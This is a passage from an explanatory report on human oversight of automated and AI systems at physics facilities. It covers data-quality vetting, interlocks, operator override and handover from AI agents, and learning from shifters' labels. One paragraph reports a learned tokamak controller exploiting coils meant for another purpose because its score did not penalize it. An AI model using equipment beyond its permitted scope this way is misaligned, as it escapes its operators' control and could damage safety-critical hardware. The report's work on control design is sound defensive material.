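| Omega Overlap | Unusual power in other sensors at the moment of the candidate | 16%, with a higher rate of false alarms |
| HVeto and PEMcheck | Noise in the main data, against noise in instrument and environmental sensors | Few, but including all three candidates that people had flagged using such sensors |

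HVeto repeatedly searches for the sensor whose glitches coincide most often with glitches in the main data. When Davis and colleagues ran it on the November 2019 candidate, it found the faulty device within five minutes of receiving the necessary data. A low overall detection rate can therefore be acceptable in a test for a rare fault.

In a check of thousands of sensors, a few will look unusual by chance. Omega Overlap corrects for this by replacing the lowest p-value, p, with 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is the number of sensors. If the lowest p-value among 1,000 sensors is 0.001, the corrected value is 0.63, so the result is unremarkable.

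A sensor can also respond to the gravitational wave itself. If the software treated that response as evidence of noise, it could reject a real event. Staff therefore push on the detector with a laser to imitate a signal and see which sensors react. They test about 5,000 sensor channels this way, and the automated vetoes exclude any channel that responds.

### Why each test has its own threshold

The software originally used the same p-value threshold for every test. At a threshold of 0.05, each test should wrongly flag about 5% of clean data. But on data from the third run, Stationarity, Glitchfind and Omega Overlap raised two to four times that many false alarms, while GSpyNetTree raised none. A stricter threshold for the first three tests and a looser one for GSpyNetTree might catch as many problems with fewer unnecessary calls.

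For the later parts of the fourth run, staff set a separate threshold for each test based on its true and false alarms in the first part. Glanzer and colleagues report that this caught more real problems and reduced false flags, but they do not say by how much.

The number of tests also matters, because any single flag calls in a person. Six independent tests that each wrongly flag 5% of clean data would together flag about 26% of it (1 − 0.95⁶). Adding a test can therefore make the report worse if it mostly detects the same problems as an existing test.

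### How often the software and people agreed

In May 2026, Davis and colleagues published a direct comparison of automated and human verdicts. They took 79 candidates from the third run, including retracted ones, and judged the data from each detector separately, which gave 204 cases after they excluded detectors that were not observing. People re-examined every case and found problems in 52.

With a threshold of 0.05 for every test, the software flagged 50 of those 52 cases, or 96%. It also flagged 37 of the 152 cases that people considered clean, or 24%. With stricter thresholds, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more problems. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it found fewer than 75% of the problems.

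False alarms become even more likely when several detectors observe the same event. If each detector's clean data had a 76% chance of passing, data from all three detectors would pass only about 44% of the time. The observed pass rate for problem-free candidates as a whole was similar, at 41%.

Davis and colleagues then worked out what would have happened if people had looked only at flagged candidates. The percentages they report correspond to about these numbers:

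| Outcome | Candidates out of 79 |
|---|---|
| No flag, so no person needed | 19 |
| Flagged, and a person agrees that there is a problem | 33 |
| Flagged, and a person overrides the software | 27 |

No candidate with a known problem would have escaped review. The software missed two problems at individual detectors, but it presumably flagged those candidates at another detector. However, the experts would have overridden 45% of the flags and would still have had to examine about three-quarters of the candidates. The software therefore flagged candidates far too readily to retract alerts by itself. The current version probably works better than these figures indicate, because the comparison used one threshold for all tests and left out iDQ, a machine-learning test used during the fourth run.

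The human verdicts are not a perfect standard either. Earlier research had found that experts differ considerably in what they count as a data quality problem, so the team judged all 79 candidates again. The new review found a problem in the data from at least one detector for four of the 27 candidates from April to September 2019 whose original notices mentioned none. The original reviewers may have seen some of these flaws and considered them harmless. Even so, a second group of experts would probably disagree with some of the 52 verdicts, in which case no automated test could match both groups perfectly.

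### The slower review after the alert

Every candidate from the fourth run also went through an offline review, whatever the rapid tests had found. Glanzer and colleagues say that 41 volunteers took part later in the run. They worked week-long shifts and could use tests that take hours as well as the rapid results. For each detector, they recorded whether it was observing and, if so, whether its data had quality issues. A separate team removed glitches where necessary, and a final reviewer completed the process.

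In the run's second part, from April 2024 to January 2025, the collaborations issued 114 public alerts for significant candidates and retracted nine. Most of the retractions followed concerns about the search programs' results. Laser light scattered inside a detector contributed to three retractions, and vibrations picked up by environmental sensors contributed to another. Of the 105 alerts that stood, 25 were for events whose data needed a glitch removed before scientists could measure the source properly, so an alert can be good enough for a telescope search well before the data are ready for a catalogue.

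| | 2016–2017 | 2019–2020 | April 2024–January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an alert | People vet every candidate | Software checks basic conditions | Software checks basic conditions |
| Soon after an alert | Further investigation if needed | A team confirms or retracts it | A team examines candidates that the tests flag |
| Alerts | 14 | 80 | 114 |
| Retracted | 1, with 7 others later dropped | 24 (30%) | 9 (8%) |

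The fall from 30% to 8% is encouraging, but it cannot all be attributed to the Data Quality Report. The detectors and search programs also changed between the runs, and most of the later retractions were not mainly about data quality. A better measure of the report's effect would be the number of candidates that passed the rapid tests but had a serious problem in the offline review. Davis and colleagues expect later publications to assess the software's performance in the fourth run.

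They also see obstacles to removing people from the rapid review altogether. An unfamiliar signal, such as two overlapping mergers or a wave that departs from general relativity, might look like a fault to software trained only on ordinary signals. An automatic system would also have to explain each problem to astronomers who are not experts on the detectors, which a person does now.

### Data quality monitoring at colliders

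Particle colliders have less need to announce an event within minutes, so their experiments can find faults and approve data in separate steps. The ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider has more than 100 million electronic channels. *ATLAS data quality operations and performance for 2015–2018 data-taking* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2020) describes how people and software checked them.

The fast checks run while the collider is operating. Software turns a sample of the data into histograms, such as a map of how often each part of the detector recorded a particle, and compares them with reference plots from good data. A shifter watches for differences and calls an expert if, for instance, part of the map goes blank, so that the detector can be repaired before it loses more data. Staffing one shifter's desk around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes three people a day, plus the experts on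 call for each part of the detector.

Experts at ATLAS certify the data later. Computers first process a small part of the data so that experts can correct the calibration and look for faults, normally within about two days. They then process the full set, and experts for each detector system record any defects. Because the data is divided into blocks of about a minute, the experts can exclude the blocks affected by a short fault and keep the rest of the run. Between 2015 and 2018, they certified 95.6% of the recorded proton collisions at the main collision energy as fit for physics analysis.

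Machine learning has mainly been used in the fast checks. At CMS, another experiment at the same collider, developers trained a neural network called an autoencoder to reproduce maps of normal data from the calorimeter, which measures the energy of electrons and photons. The network reproduces unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large difference between the original and its copy indicates a possible fault and its location. The CMS calorimeter group reported in 2024 that the system had found problems in live data that the existing checks had missed.

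Automated checks relieve shifters of some of the work of searching thousands of similar plots for faults, where they can easily miss a rare one. Experts still need to judge during certification whether a fault matters, because a few dead channels may be irrelevant to one physics analysis and ruin another. Developers are also experimenting with programs that learn from shifters' verdicts.

### Analysts who correct automatic lists of earthquakes

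The International Data Centre in Vienna has used a similar two-stage process for more than two decades. The centre serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, and receives data from a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors. Software matches signals from different stations and produces lists of possible events within hours. Analysts review the signals and issue a corrected bulletin days later.

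The analysts' corrections are extensive. Around 2010, researchers developing a replacement for the software estimated that it missed roughly 30% of the real events in the relevant range and that about half of the events it listed were false. For every 100 real events, the automatic list would then contain about 70 real and 70 false ones, so analysts would have to remove the 70 false events and add the 30 missing ones to correct it completely.

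Adding the missing events is harder than removing the false ones. An analyst can check a listed event by looking at the signals the software linked together, but has to search the signals the software left unexplained to find a missing one. A review screen that showed only the software's list would prevent nearly a third of the corrections in this example. Gravitational-wave reviewers face the same limitation, because the Data Quality Report starts only after a search program has found a candidate.

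The analysts also miss events. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) describes a statistical program that missed about 60% fewer events than the software then in use and found some events that were absent from the analysts' bulletin. A facility therefore needs independent evidence, such as data from a local seismic network with more stations, before it counts a disagreement between software and analysts as the software's error.

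### The dispute over the A-Lab's materials

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, software chooses the ingredients and heating conditions for inorganic powders, robots mix and heat the samples, and machine learning interprets their X-ray diffraction patterns. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023), as first published, reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

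The claim depended on identifying the products correctly. A diffraction pattern consists of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's software proposed which compounds were present, then used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of their structures until the calculated pattern resembles the measured one. A poor fit, or a good fit to the wrong structure, could make a known material look like a new one.

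Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the analysis. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and colleagues then examined every product the paper had claimed. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that the work had discovered no new materials. They found that automated refinement was not yet reliable, and that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share positions in the crystal. The predictions had assumed that each element had its own positions, and the software had accepted the products as new ordered compounds.

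Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, acknowledged that a person could refine the diffraction data better than the laboratory's software, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This defence has some merit, because the robots did run for 17 days and the critics' main objections concern what the powders were, not whether the laboratory could plan and carry out the work. Misidentified products may still have affected the planning, though, because the system used its analysis of each product to choose what to try next.

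The critics have the stronger case on the question of discovery. The paper's title included the word "novel", which readers would take to mean that the compounds themselves were new. There were only a few dozen products, so before publication, experts in diffraction could have refined each pattern by hand, searched for known disordered versions of each compound, and used a second kind of measurement on the uncertain ones. This would have taken much longer than the automatic analysis, but the results were not urgent in the way that alerts to telescopes are.

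### When a release can be taken back

Retracting a gravitational-wave alert does little harm if the retraction arrives before astronomers have done much in response. Many wide-field telescopes need about an hour to begin observing, and half of the rapid response team's decisions in the third run took 35 minutes or less. Waiting for approval can lose valuable observations, because a fading source may be most informative in the first hours. If the collaborations had held each of the 114 alerts in the second part of the fourth run for 35 minutes, they would have delayed 105 sound alerts to stop nine that they later retracted. Releasing alerts first and checking them immediately afterwards is therefore reasonable, as long as the alerts are clearly provisional and retractions reach everyone who received them.

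Retracting a result becomes more disruptive as more people use it. Telescope time spent on a false alert cannot be recovered, and frequent retractions could lead astronomers to ignore real alerts. Whether to wait for a person to confirm an alert also depends on who receives it. The operators of a small, idle telescope lose little by following up immediately, but a large observatory may have to interrupt another group's programme and could reasonably wait for confirmation.

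If experts find a fault in collider data after certification, they can issue a new list of good data and keep the old one for reference. This takes fairly little work while the data remain inside the collaboration, but after publication someone has to find and repeat every analysis that used data from the faulty period. Correction also depends on the experiment having kept the original data. It cannot recover collisions that a faulty filter discarded before recording.

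A claimed discovery is hard to take back, even if a journal corrects or retracts the paper. The claim may already have reached news reports, materials databases and the training data of other models, and nobody has a list of everyone who relied on it. An accusation that a country has tested a nuclear weapon would be even harder to undo, which is a good reason to treat the automatic seismic lists as material for analysts and not as findings. Experts should check the evidence before releases like these, since a delay of days or weeks usually does little harm by comparison.

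## Stopping the system and taking manual control

A facility can often withdraw a released result, but it cannot undo damage to a magnet or a sample. Facilities therefore have several safeguards, from electronics that stop an instrument in under a millisecond to staff who correct a mistake hours later. Operators can override an AI system only if they have time to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. Running the machine by hand afterwards takes skills that operators may lose if the AI usually runs it.

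### Protection from microseconds to hours

Each of the two beams in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) can store 362 MJ, roughly the energy of 80 kg of explosives. *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* (Lindstrom, Bélanger et al., 2020) reports that engineers treat a sudden loss of more than 1 MJ as critical because it could damage equipment. One megajoule is less than 0.3% of the energy one beam can store.

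The main protection is to steer both beams out of the ring and into large absorbing blocks, which is called a beam dump. It takes four steps:

- **Detection:** the fastest monitors of magnet current need about 20 microseconds, and monitors that detect particles escaping from the beam need about 80.
- **Signal:** the interlock system takes up to 100 microseconds to pass the request to the dump system.
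- **Synchronization:** the dump magnets wait up to 89 microseconds, the time of one turn around the ring, for a short gap in the beam.
- **Extraction:** the beam takes another 89 microseconds to leave the ring.

The last three steps take up to 278 microseconds, so a dump that starts with the beam-loss monitors takes about 360 microseconds. Some monitors also need a few turns to confirm that a signal is not noise. The design rule therefore requires that no failure cause critical losses in fewer than ten turns, or about 890 microseconds. *Machine Protection, Interlocks and Availability* (2017) describes one failure that can reach damaging levels in ten turns. Even if an operator pressed a button only a quarter of a second after a warning, the beam would already have gone round about 2,800 times.

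Even dust can cause beam losses too fast for a person to stop. Grains tens of micrometres across sometimes fall into the beam and scatter particles for about a millisecond. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (Wenninger, 2016) reports that they caused around 20 beam dumps a year between 2010 and 2012. No equipment has failed in these cases, so only the beam-loss monitors can detect the problem.

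Software interlocks are slower than hardware interlocks but can compare information from many systems. The LHC's software runs more than 5,000 tests on data from up to about 2,500 devices, and takes seconds to react. *Software Interlocking* (Wenninger, 2005), an early set of slides on the idea, describes such a system as neither real-time nor fully fail-safe. It can still prevent problems, for instance by blocking a beam when a power supply it needs is off. With a limit on an individual command, by contrast, the software checks the command before sending it, so the hardware never receives a value outside the limit.

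A separate safety system can also put equipment into a safe state automatically. At ATLAS, the ordinary control system prepares the detector to take data, and an independent Detector Safety System can override it and shut equipment down. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) presents this separation as a basic feature of detector protection.

| Layer | Example | Time to act |
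|---|---|---|
| Hardware interlock | LHC beam dump | About 0.3–0.4 milliseconds, plus any time to confirm the signal |
| Software interlock | LHC software tests | Seconds |
| Automatic return to a safe state | ATLAS Detector Safety System | Depends on the equipment |
| Operator's stop | Inhibit buttons connected to the LHC interlocks | About 0.3 milliseconds after the press, plus the time to notice and decide |
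| Later rollback | Retraction of a gravitational-wave alert | Median of 35 minutes for experts to confirm or retract in the third run |

How quickly a facility must be able to stop the system depends on how quickly each failure causes harm. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016) lists this among the most important facts about a failure, along with its probability and potential damage. An operator has time to stop an AI agent that is slowly moving a sample out of the X-ray beam, but may not have time to stop one that sends the wrong current to a critical magnet.

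A protective device can also cause harm if it acts at the wrong time. Engineers designed a new system to protect the focusing magnets of the upgraded LHC when they lose superconductivity. Lindstrom and colleagues found that if this system fired by mistake, it would disturb the beam faster than any other known failure in the collider, and they proposed a change to its circuit. A facility that adds an automatic "return to safe" function to an AI system should test what happens if that function triggers during normal operation.

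### The order of authority

An operator should be able to override the AI at any time, but neither the operator nor the AI should be able to override an interlock during normal operation. Du and colleagues recommend this order of authority for the Advanced Photon Source (APS), where existing machine protection would override agents.

The LHC has a narrow exception for testing. Staff may mask certain interlocks, so that the system ignores them, but only while the beam is too weak to damage the accelerator. Reliable measurements of beam intensity and energy determine when this is allowed. Once the beam exceeds the limit, nobody can mask any interlock, even if they are sure an alarm is false.

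People still control the interlocks by setting their thresholds in advance. A panel of protection experts decides on changes, and the equipment accepts a new critical setting only with a digital signature from an authorized expert. An operator who disagrees with a threshold can ask the panel to review it, but cannot change it mid-shift to save a run.

Stopping the machine also requires less authority than restarting it. An LHC operator can request a beam dump by pressing a button. Afterwards, the accelerator accepts no new beam until software has collected and analysed data from the event and the crew has signed the result. If the analysis finds a critical problem, only a machine protection expert can allow a restart. The same arrangement would suit AI agents. Anyone on shift could stop an agent, but only someone who understands the cause of the stop could let it continue.

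Interlocks protect only against hazards that people have foreseen well enough. In September 2008, a faulty joint between two LHC magnets caused an electric arc during tests without beam. Wenninger reports that the accident damaged about 700 metres of the accelerator and that 53 magnets had to be repaired or replaced. According to Sakharov, helium escaped much faster than in the worst credible accident that an earlier risk analysis had considered. Someone who sees an unfamiliar danger should therefore be able to stop the machine even when every interlock indicates that it is safe.

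### Rules for agents at the Advanced Photon Source

Du and colleagues recommend exclusive control of hardware, immediate operator override and a limit on how often an agent may send commands. They would also allow only approved classes of commands.

A rate limit gives the operator more time. Suppose each command moves a motor by 0.1 mm and an operator needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake. At ten commands a second, the motor would travel 30 mm in that time, but at one command a second it would travel only 3 mm.

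The accelerator already has process variables, called "run-control" variables, that show when a process is changing a piece of equipment. The control software then blocks new automated processes from launching, but it does not stop the one already running. Du and colleagues would add similar guards to the agent's own software, because an agent can issue several commands in parallel.

One proposal is a common lock for every program that can change an instrument, including agents, notebooks and graphical interfaces. The lock would record who holds it and what it covers, and expire safely if the holder crashes. An operator could revoke it at any time. The lock should be in the shared layer of the control system closest to the hardware, because a lock inside one agent's software cannot stop commands from other programs.

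Revoking a lock only prevents further commands, so a motor that is already moving may continue. The operator also needs a stop command that acts directly on the hardware, preferably by a route that does not depend on the agent. According to minutes of a CERN meeting, an older system at the Super Proton Synchrotron had dedicated hardware connected to the emergency dump and to four physical switches in the control room.

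Du and colleagues report no measurements of how quickly operators at the APS take control or how often they need to.

### A handover step by step

If an agent is mapping a sample at an APS beamline through the Bluesky Queue Server and the scan begins to drift off the sample, the operator has to do six things, each of which can go wrong.

1. **Notice the problem.** A drifting scan is easy to see if someone is looking at the images. Other faults are harder to detect, because automation can correct for them until it runs out of range. A feedback system might keep the electron beam steady while the current in one correcting magnet climbs towards its limit. An alarm on the size of the corrections would reveal this sooner than an alarm on the beam's position. An agent can also keep running after its supply of data has failed, so a display should show when it last received a valid measurement.

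2. **Stop new commands.** Typing "stop" in the chat may not work. In a simple agent, a long measurement blocks the program, so the agent cannot respond to the message until the measurement ends. Revoking the agent's lock is more reliable because the control layer then rejects its next command. The operator also has to stop any second agent that is working on the same instrument.

3. **Deal with commands already accepted.** There may be a measurement in progress and others waiting. The Queue Server can accept a request to pause or stop while a measurement is running. But BAIT MCP, the tool server described earlier, can also run a measurement immediately without placing it in the queue, so an empty queue does not prove that the instrument is idle. A request that received no reply may still have gone through, and sending it again could repeat the action. Du and colleagues say that software should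 report a cancellation as complete only after the system carrying out the command has confirmed it.

4. **Establish the machine's state.** The operator should read the motor positions, shutter and detector status from the control system and not rely on the agent's account of what it did. An interrupted operation may be only partly complete, with the motor in its new position but the shutter still open. The LHC makes this step easier by saving recent data from all key systems whenever it dumps the beam, so that the crew can reconstruct the order of events.

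5. **Restore known settings.** Saved settings may be wrong if someone has since remounted the sample or replaced a component. The order of changes can matter as well. Sakharov argues that a facility must check the path between two states as well as the states themselves. Two motors might be safe in both their present and saved positions but collide if the wrong one moves first.

6. **Resume by hand.** A cautious first step can reveal a remaining fault before it does damage. The LHC accepts only a weak test beam when the ring is empty, and the crew can inject an intense beam only when another is already circulating. At a beamline, the operator could start with a short exposure on an unimportant part of the sample. The manual controls also have to work without the AI. B-PILOT, the program that contains the AutoPILOT assistant, meets this requirement because it can run without the assistant.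 The operator should keep the lock until the check is finished, in case the agent automatically retries its last task.

The handover is complete when a new measurement shows that the instrument works properly, because a message that the restore command has finished shows only that the software sent the settings.

### Why people who only monitor take over badly

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the most influential account of why manual takeover is difficult. It mainly discusses industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers often automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, but taking over requires skills that people keep mainly by controlling the process themselves.

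An experienced operator changes a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An expert who has only watched for months may lose this manual skill and start to behave like a novice. If the process then swings back and forth, the operator cannot easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or their own timing is poor. Operators are also likely to take over when something unusual has happened and the work is harder than normal.

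Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time to do this, and so acts on much less information.

Bainbridge, citing studies of attention, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In the best-known of these experiments, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half-hour and one in four during the second. Facilities can use alarms instead of constant monitoring, but then someone has to notice if an alarm fails.

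Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested how well people take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with help from a computer adviser, whose role ranged from giving suggestions to making the choices. When the adviser failed, people who had left the choices to it took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than those who had been working manually. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Keeping people more involved in the decisions reduced it.

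Neither experiment took place at a scientific facility. A clock and a navigation exercise are much simpler than an accelerator, and trained operators have years of experience. The results are good evidence that passive monitoring can slow a takeover, but they cannot be used to estimate how many minutes a beamline would lose.

Some staff at SLAC share the concern. Daniel Ratner, the head of the laboratory's machine learning initiative, says in the particle physics magazine Symmetry that heavy automation gives operators less visibility into the system and makes it harder to recover from a fault. The logbook study described earlier suggests that adjusting the magnets far upstream is one skill at risk, because operators seem to learn it only with experience. If an AI system took over that tuning, newer operators would have few chances to practise it.

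The loss of manual skill may take years to appear. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time still depended on people who had learned to run them by hand. Similarly, a facility that introduces AI tuning today may see no decline in manual takeovers at first, because its operators learned their work without it. The effect on takeovers will become clear only when most operators have never tuned the machine themselves.

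### When operators should leave the automation running

Taking over is a mistake if a person would do worse than the automatic system. Bainbridge described a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because people still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

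The LHC's record supports leaving fast protection alone even though it sometimes stops the machine unnecessarily. During high-intensity operation in 2012, operators ended only about one in three fills (periods with the same stored beam), and the protection system ended the rest. Faults in the protection equipment caused roughly 14% of the beam dumps. Collisions lasted six hours on average, but eight to 12 would have been best.

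These interruptions wasted time, but Wenninger reports that no failure leading to beam loss damaged a component. To prevent a false dump, an operator would have to recognize it as false within a fraction of a millisecond, so the better remedy is to make the protection equipment more reliable. About 65% of the false dumps came from the system that protects the superconducting magnets, where radiation was disturbing the electronics.

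With more time, the operator must choose whether to leave the system on, stop it or take manual control. For a scan that is going wrong at a single beamline, stopping is usually best because a short pause disrupts little. Stopping the whole accelerator is much more disruptive, so it may be better to leave a working feedback system on while staff investigate. Manual control makes sense when the process changes slowly enough for the operator to understand it first. Bainbridge thought that manual shutdown was usable only if the process could be left alone for several minutes. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommended a reliable automatic response, and said that the plant should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

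### Learned controllers in accelerators and fusion devices

Some facilities have tested controllers that learn their behaviour, usually through reinforcement learning, instead of following rules written by engineers. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and learns which ones earn a high score. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, reviews these controllers, some of which have run on real accelerators. On dedicated hardware they can respond within microseconds, and some handle faults and bad measurements better than conventional controllers do. An operator who takes over because a sensor has failed might therefore remove the controller just when it is most useful. However, safety remains an open problem in the field, and a controller's tolerance of one fault is little evidence that it will tolerate another.

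Experiments on tokamaks, which use magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas called plasma, show why a fallback is necessary. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a learned controller that keeps the plasma at the right height. Loss of vertical control had caused many of the device's recent disruptions, in which the plasma collapses. The controller worked in tests on the machine, but it was clearly less accurate while the plasma current was ramping down. It could not adapt to the new conditions during the run.

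The team kept two conventional controllers for comparison, and either could serve as a fallback. The existing one was imperfect, and the plasma's height varied by centimetres in one shape. A fallback that performs worse than the learned controller in normal conditions may still be the better choice when conditions change, because engineers know its weaknesses.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a learned controller that adjusted how fast different parts of the plasma rotated in the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The controller took over 1.5 seconds into the run, after the plasma current had finished ramping up, and so avoided one difficult phase. When the target changed at three seconds, it adjusted the heating power, turning force and gas supply in a physically sensible way, but it missed its targets by a consistent margin. The EXL-50U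 results suggest that staff should also consider switching to a conventional controller before the current ramps down.

The plasma can move too quickly for a person to provide this fallback by hand. The operator should instead set the conditions for the switch beforehand, such as a maximum position error or the start of a new phase, and be able to order an early switch. The conventional controller should receive live measurements throughout the run. Otherwise, it would have the same difficulty as a person who takes over without knowing the current state of the process.

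Limits on the learned controller must also cover which equipment it may use. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a tokamak experiment in which the controller helped to stabilize the plasma with coils meant for a different purpose. The controller had no information about that purpose, and its score did not penalize using the coils. On another machine, the same behaviour could overload a component or take away a coil that the safety system needed. A list of permitted coils and currents, enforced outside the controller, would prevent this.

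### Keeping operators in practice

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. At an accelerator, this could mean tuning the beam manually once a week while the AI system is off. The beam may be worse for a while, so the best time is during machine studies or the restart after maintenance, when users are not taking data. For tasks that nobody can do by hand, such as fast orbit correction, operators can instead practise recognizing a failure, switching to the fallback and restarting the system.

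Simulators let operators train on faults that would be dangerous or expensive to create on the real machine. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but Bainbridge thought that fast, accurate reactions required a very realistic one. If operators have to recognize a fault from changes over time, the simulator has to reproduce those changes. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has imagined, so some exercises should present problems new to the operator and train general methods of diagnosis. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

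A drill for an AI-run beamline could follow the six steps of the handover. The trainer might leave one measurement running outside the queue, or supply saved settings that no longer match the sample, to see whether the operator finds the problem. Some drills should happen at night, when help is hardest to get, with the usual one or two people on duty.

SLAC also planned to use its observations of the roughly 20 people who operate its X-ray laser to train novices faster, according to Symmetry. The article describes the project at an early stage, so it reports no measured improvement.

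A facility can test whether practice works by recording how long operators take to notice a fault, stop the commands and reach a safe state, and how many wrong actions they take. With only about 20 operators, differences between individuals could easily hide the effect of training, so it would be better to test the same people repeatedly before and after a period of manual practice, using different faults of similar difficulty. If their times get longer in the months after the AI system arrives, the facility can add more manual sessions.

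## Using operators' corrections to change the system

Developers can use operators' stored corrections to change what an AI system does next time, but these corrections are an incomplete record of the system's mistakes because people correct only what they see. Data quality monitoring at particle colliders is a good place to study this problem, since shifters there already label histograms as good or bad.

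### A prototype that learns from shifters

*Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments* (Jullian Parra, Del Pianta Pérez and colleagues, 2024) proposed training software entirely from shifters' labels. A large experiment needs hundreds of shifters a year, who apply different standards and cannot inspect every histogram. A model trained once would soon be out of date because beam conditions and detector settings keep changing.

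The prototype has two parts, both small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The predictor labels each histogram good or bad. The checker then decides, from the histogram and the predictor's label, whether to call a shifter. If it does not, there is still a 10% chance that a shifter labels the histogram.

When a shifter's label is available, the predictor receives a reward of +1 for agreeing with it and −1 for disagreeing. The checker receives a reward of ω − 0.1 for each call, where ω is the probability that the predictor gave to the label the shifter did not choose. The 0.1 is a penalty for interrupting someone.

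| Predictor's probabilities | Checker's reward if the shifter answers "good" | Checker's reward if the shifter answers "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good 0.98, bad 0.02 | 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08 | 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88 |
| Good 0.60, bad 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.1 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.1 = 0.50 |

When the predictor is unsure, ω exceeds the 0.1 penalty for a call whatever the shifter answers. If the predictor is nearly certain, ω is a little below the penalty when the prediction is right and far above it when the prediction is wrong. If the predictor's probabilities are calibrated and the less likely label has probability q, ω averages 2q(1 − q), which equals the penalty when q is about 5%. Doubling the penalty to 0.2 would move that point to about 11%, so shifters would get fewer calls and the predictor fewer labels.

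The checker gets no reward when it does not call, so it could learn never to call. The training method discourages this by favouring some randomness in the checker's choices. The random 10% of labels do not prevent this, because they train only the predictor.

### What the experiments tested

All the data were synthetic. The software generated each data point, a single histogram with 100 bins, from a Gaussian or exponential curve with a little noise. A real shifter, by contrast, has to judge many histograms together. The team repeated each of these tests ten times with different random seeds.

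| Test | Labels from the simulated shifter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 states, with a new shape for good histograms from the 1,000th | One for every histogram | Accuracy rises, drops at the change and recovers |
| 2,000 states in constant conditions | One for every histogram, 30% of them flipped at random | Accuracy exceeds the labels' own 70% |
| The same, with shifters who sometimes copy the algorithm | 30% flipped at random before any copying | Accuracy still exceeds 70% |
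| 2,000 episodes with the checker, and new conditions after 1,000 | Correct, but only after a call or in the random 10% | Calls are frequent at the start and after the change, and rare otherwise |

The predictor can become more accurate than the labels it was trained on because the errors in those labels were random. Among many similar histograms from a broken detector, about 70% are labelled "bad", so "bad" is the best answer for all of them.

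In the copying test, the shifter's chance of adopting the algorithm's answer rose from below 1% when the algorithm's stated confidence was 0.6 to about 94% when it was 0.8. The algorithm still learned under these conditions, but Jullian Parra and colleagues point out that it would stop learning if shifters always copied, because the labels would then only repeat the algorithm's own answers.

Every histogram had a label in the tests with noisy or copying shifters, while the test of the checker used perfect labels. In a control room, only a selected few histograms would have labels, and those labels would be imperfect. The team expects noise to have a similar effect under those conditions but did not test this.

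Shared errors are a more serious problem. If every shifter mistakes a harmless pattern for a fault, the labels agree with one another and the predictor learns the mistake. The team considers this kind of bias the main obstacle to real use. It suggests building reference histograms from the shifters' decisions and having detector experts check them from time to time.

### Tests on real detector data

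The 2025 journal version of the work added a preliminary test at LHCb, another experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. According to Anzalone, an agent trained only on synthetic data agreed with shifters on 91% of the good points and 75% of the bad ones, out of 2,300 points in total. If one point in ten were bad, such an agent would correctly flag 75 of the 100 bad points in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 81 good ones. The shifters' labels may also contain errors. As of 2026, Anzalone knew of no other test of this system on real data.

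Some of the same researchers have since developed a simpler method. *DINAMO* (Gavrikov, García Pardiñas and Garfagnini, 2025) describes software that keeps a reference histogram with an uncertainty for each bin. The software compares each new run with the reference and sends the run to a person if the overall difference is too large. It also shows which bins differ most. If a bin normally holds 20% of the counts but now holds 23%, and the combined uncertainty is one percentage point, the display shows a difference of three standard deviations.

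The software uses people's labels to update the reference. When a shifter confirms that a run is good, the software moves the reference towards that run, while a bad run leaves the reference unchanged. One label is enough to correct the system, and an expert can see the effect in the histogram. In 2025, LHCb was commissioning the version without machine learning for use after data collection.

In *Deep Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics Experiments*, Steen tested a similar statistical method and two neural networks on 1,183 LHCb runs from 2018, 113 of which shifters had labelled as anomalous. Each model assessed a run before training on its label, as it would have to in operation.

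| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy (average of the rates for good and bad runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Updated reference histogram | 75% | 81% |
| Transformer trained on each new label | 87% | 87% |
| Autoencoder trained on good runs | 91% | 76% |

The autoencoder has the highest ordinary accuracy, but a program that called every run good would score about 90% on that measure. The transformer scores best of the three on the more informative measure. Steen also reports confirmed cases of good runs labeled bad and bad runs labeled good, so none of these percentages is exact.

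### Why a log of overrides misleads

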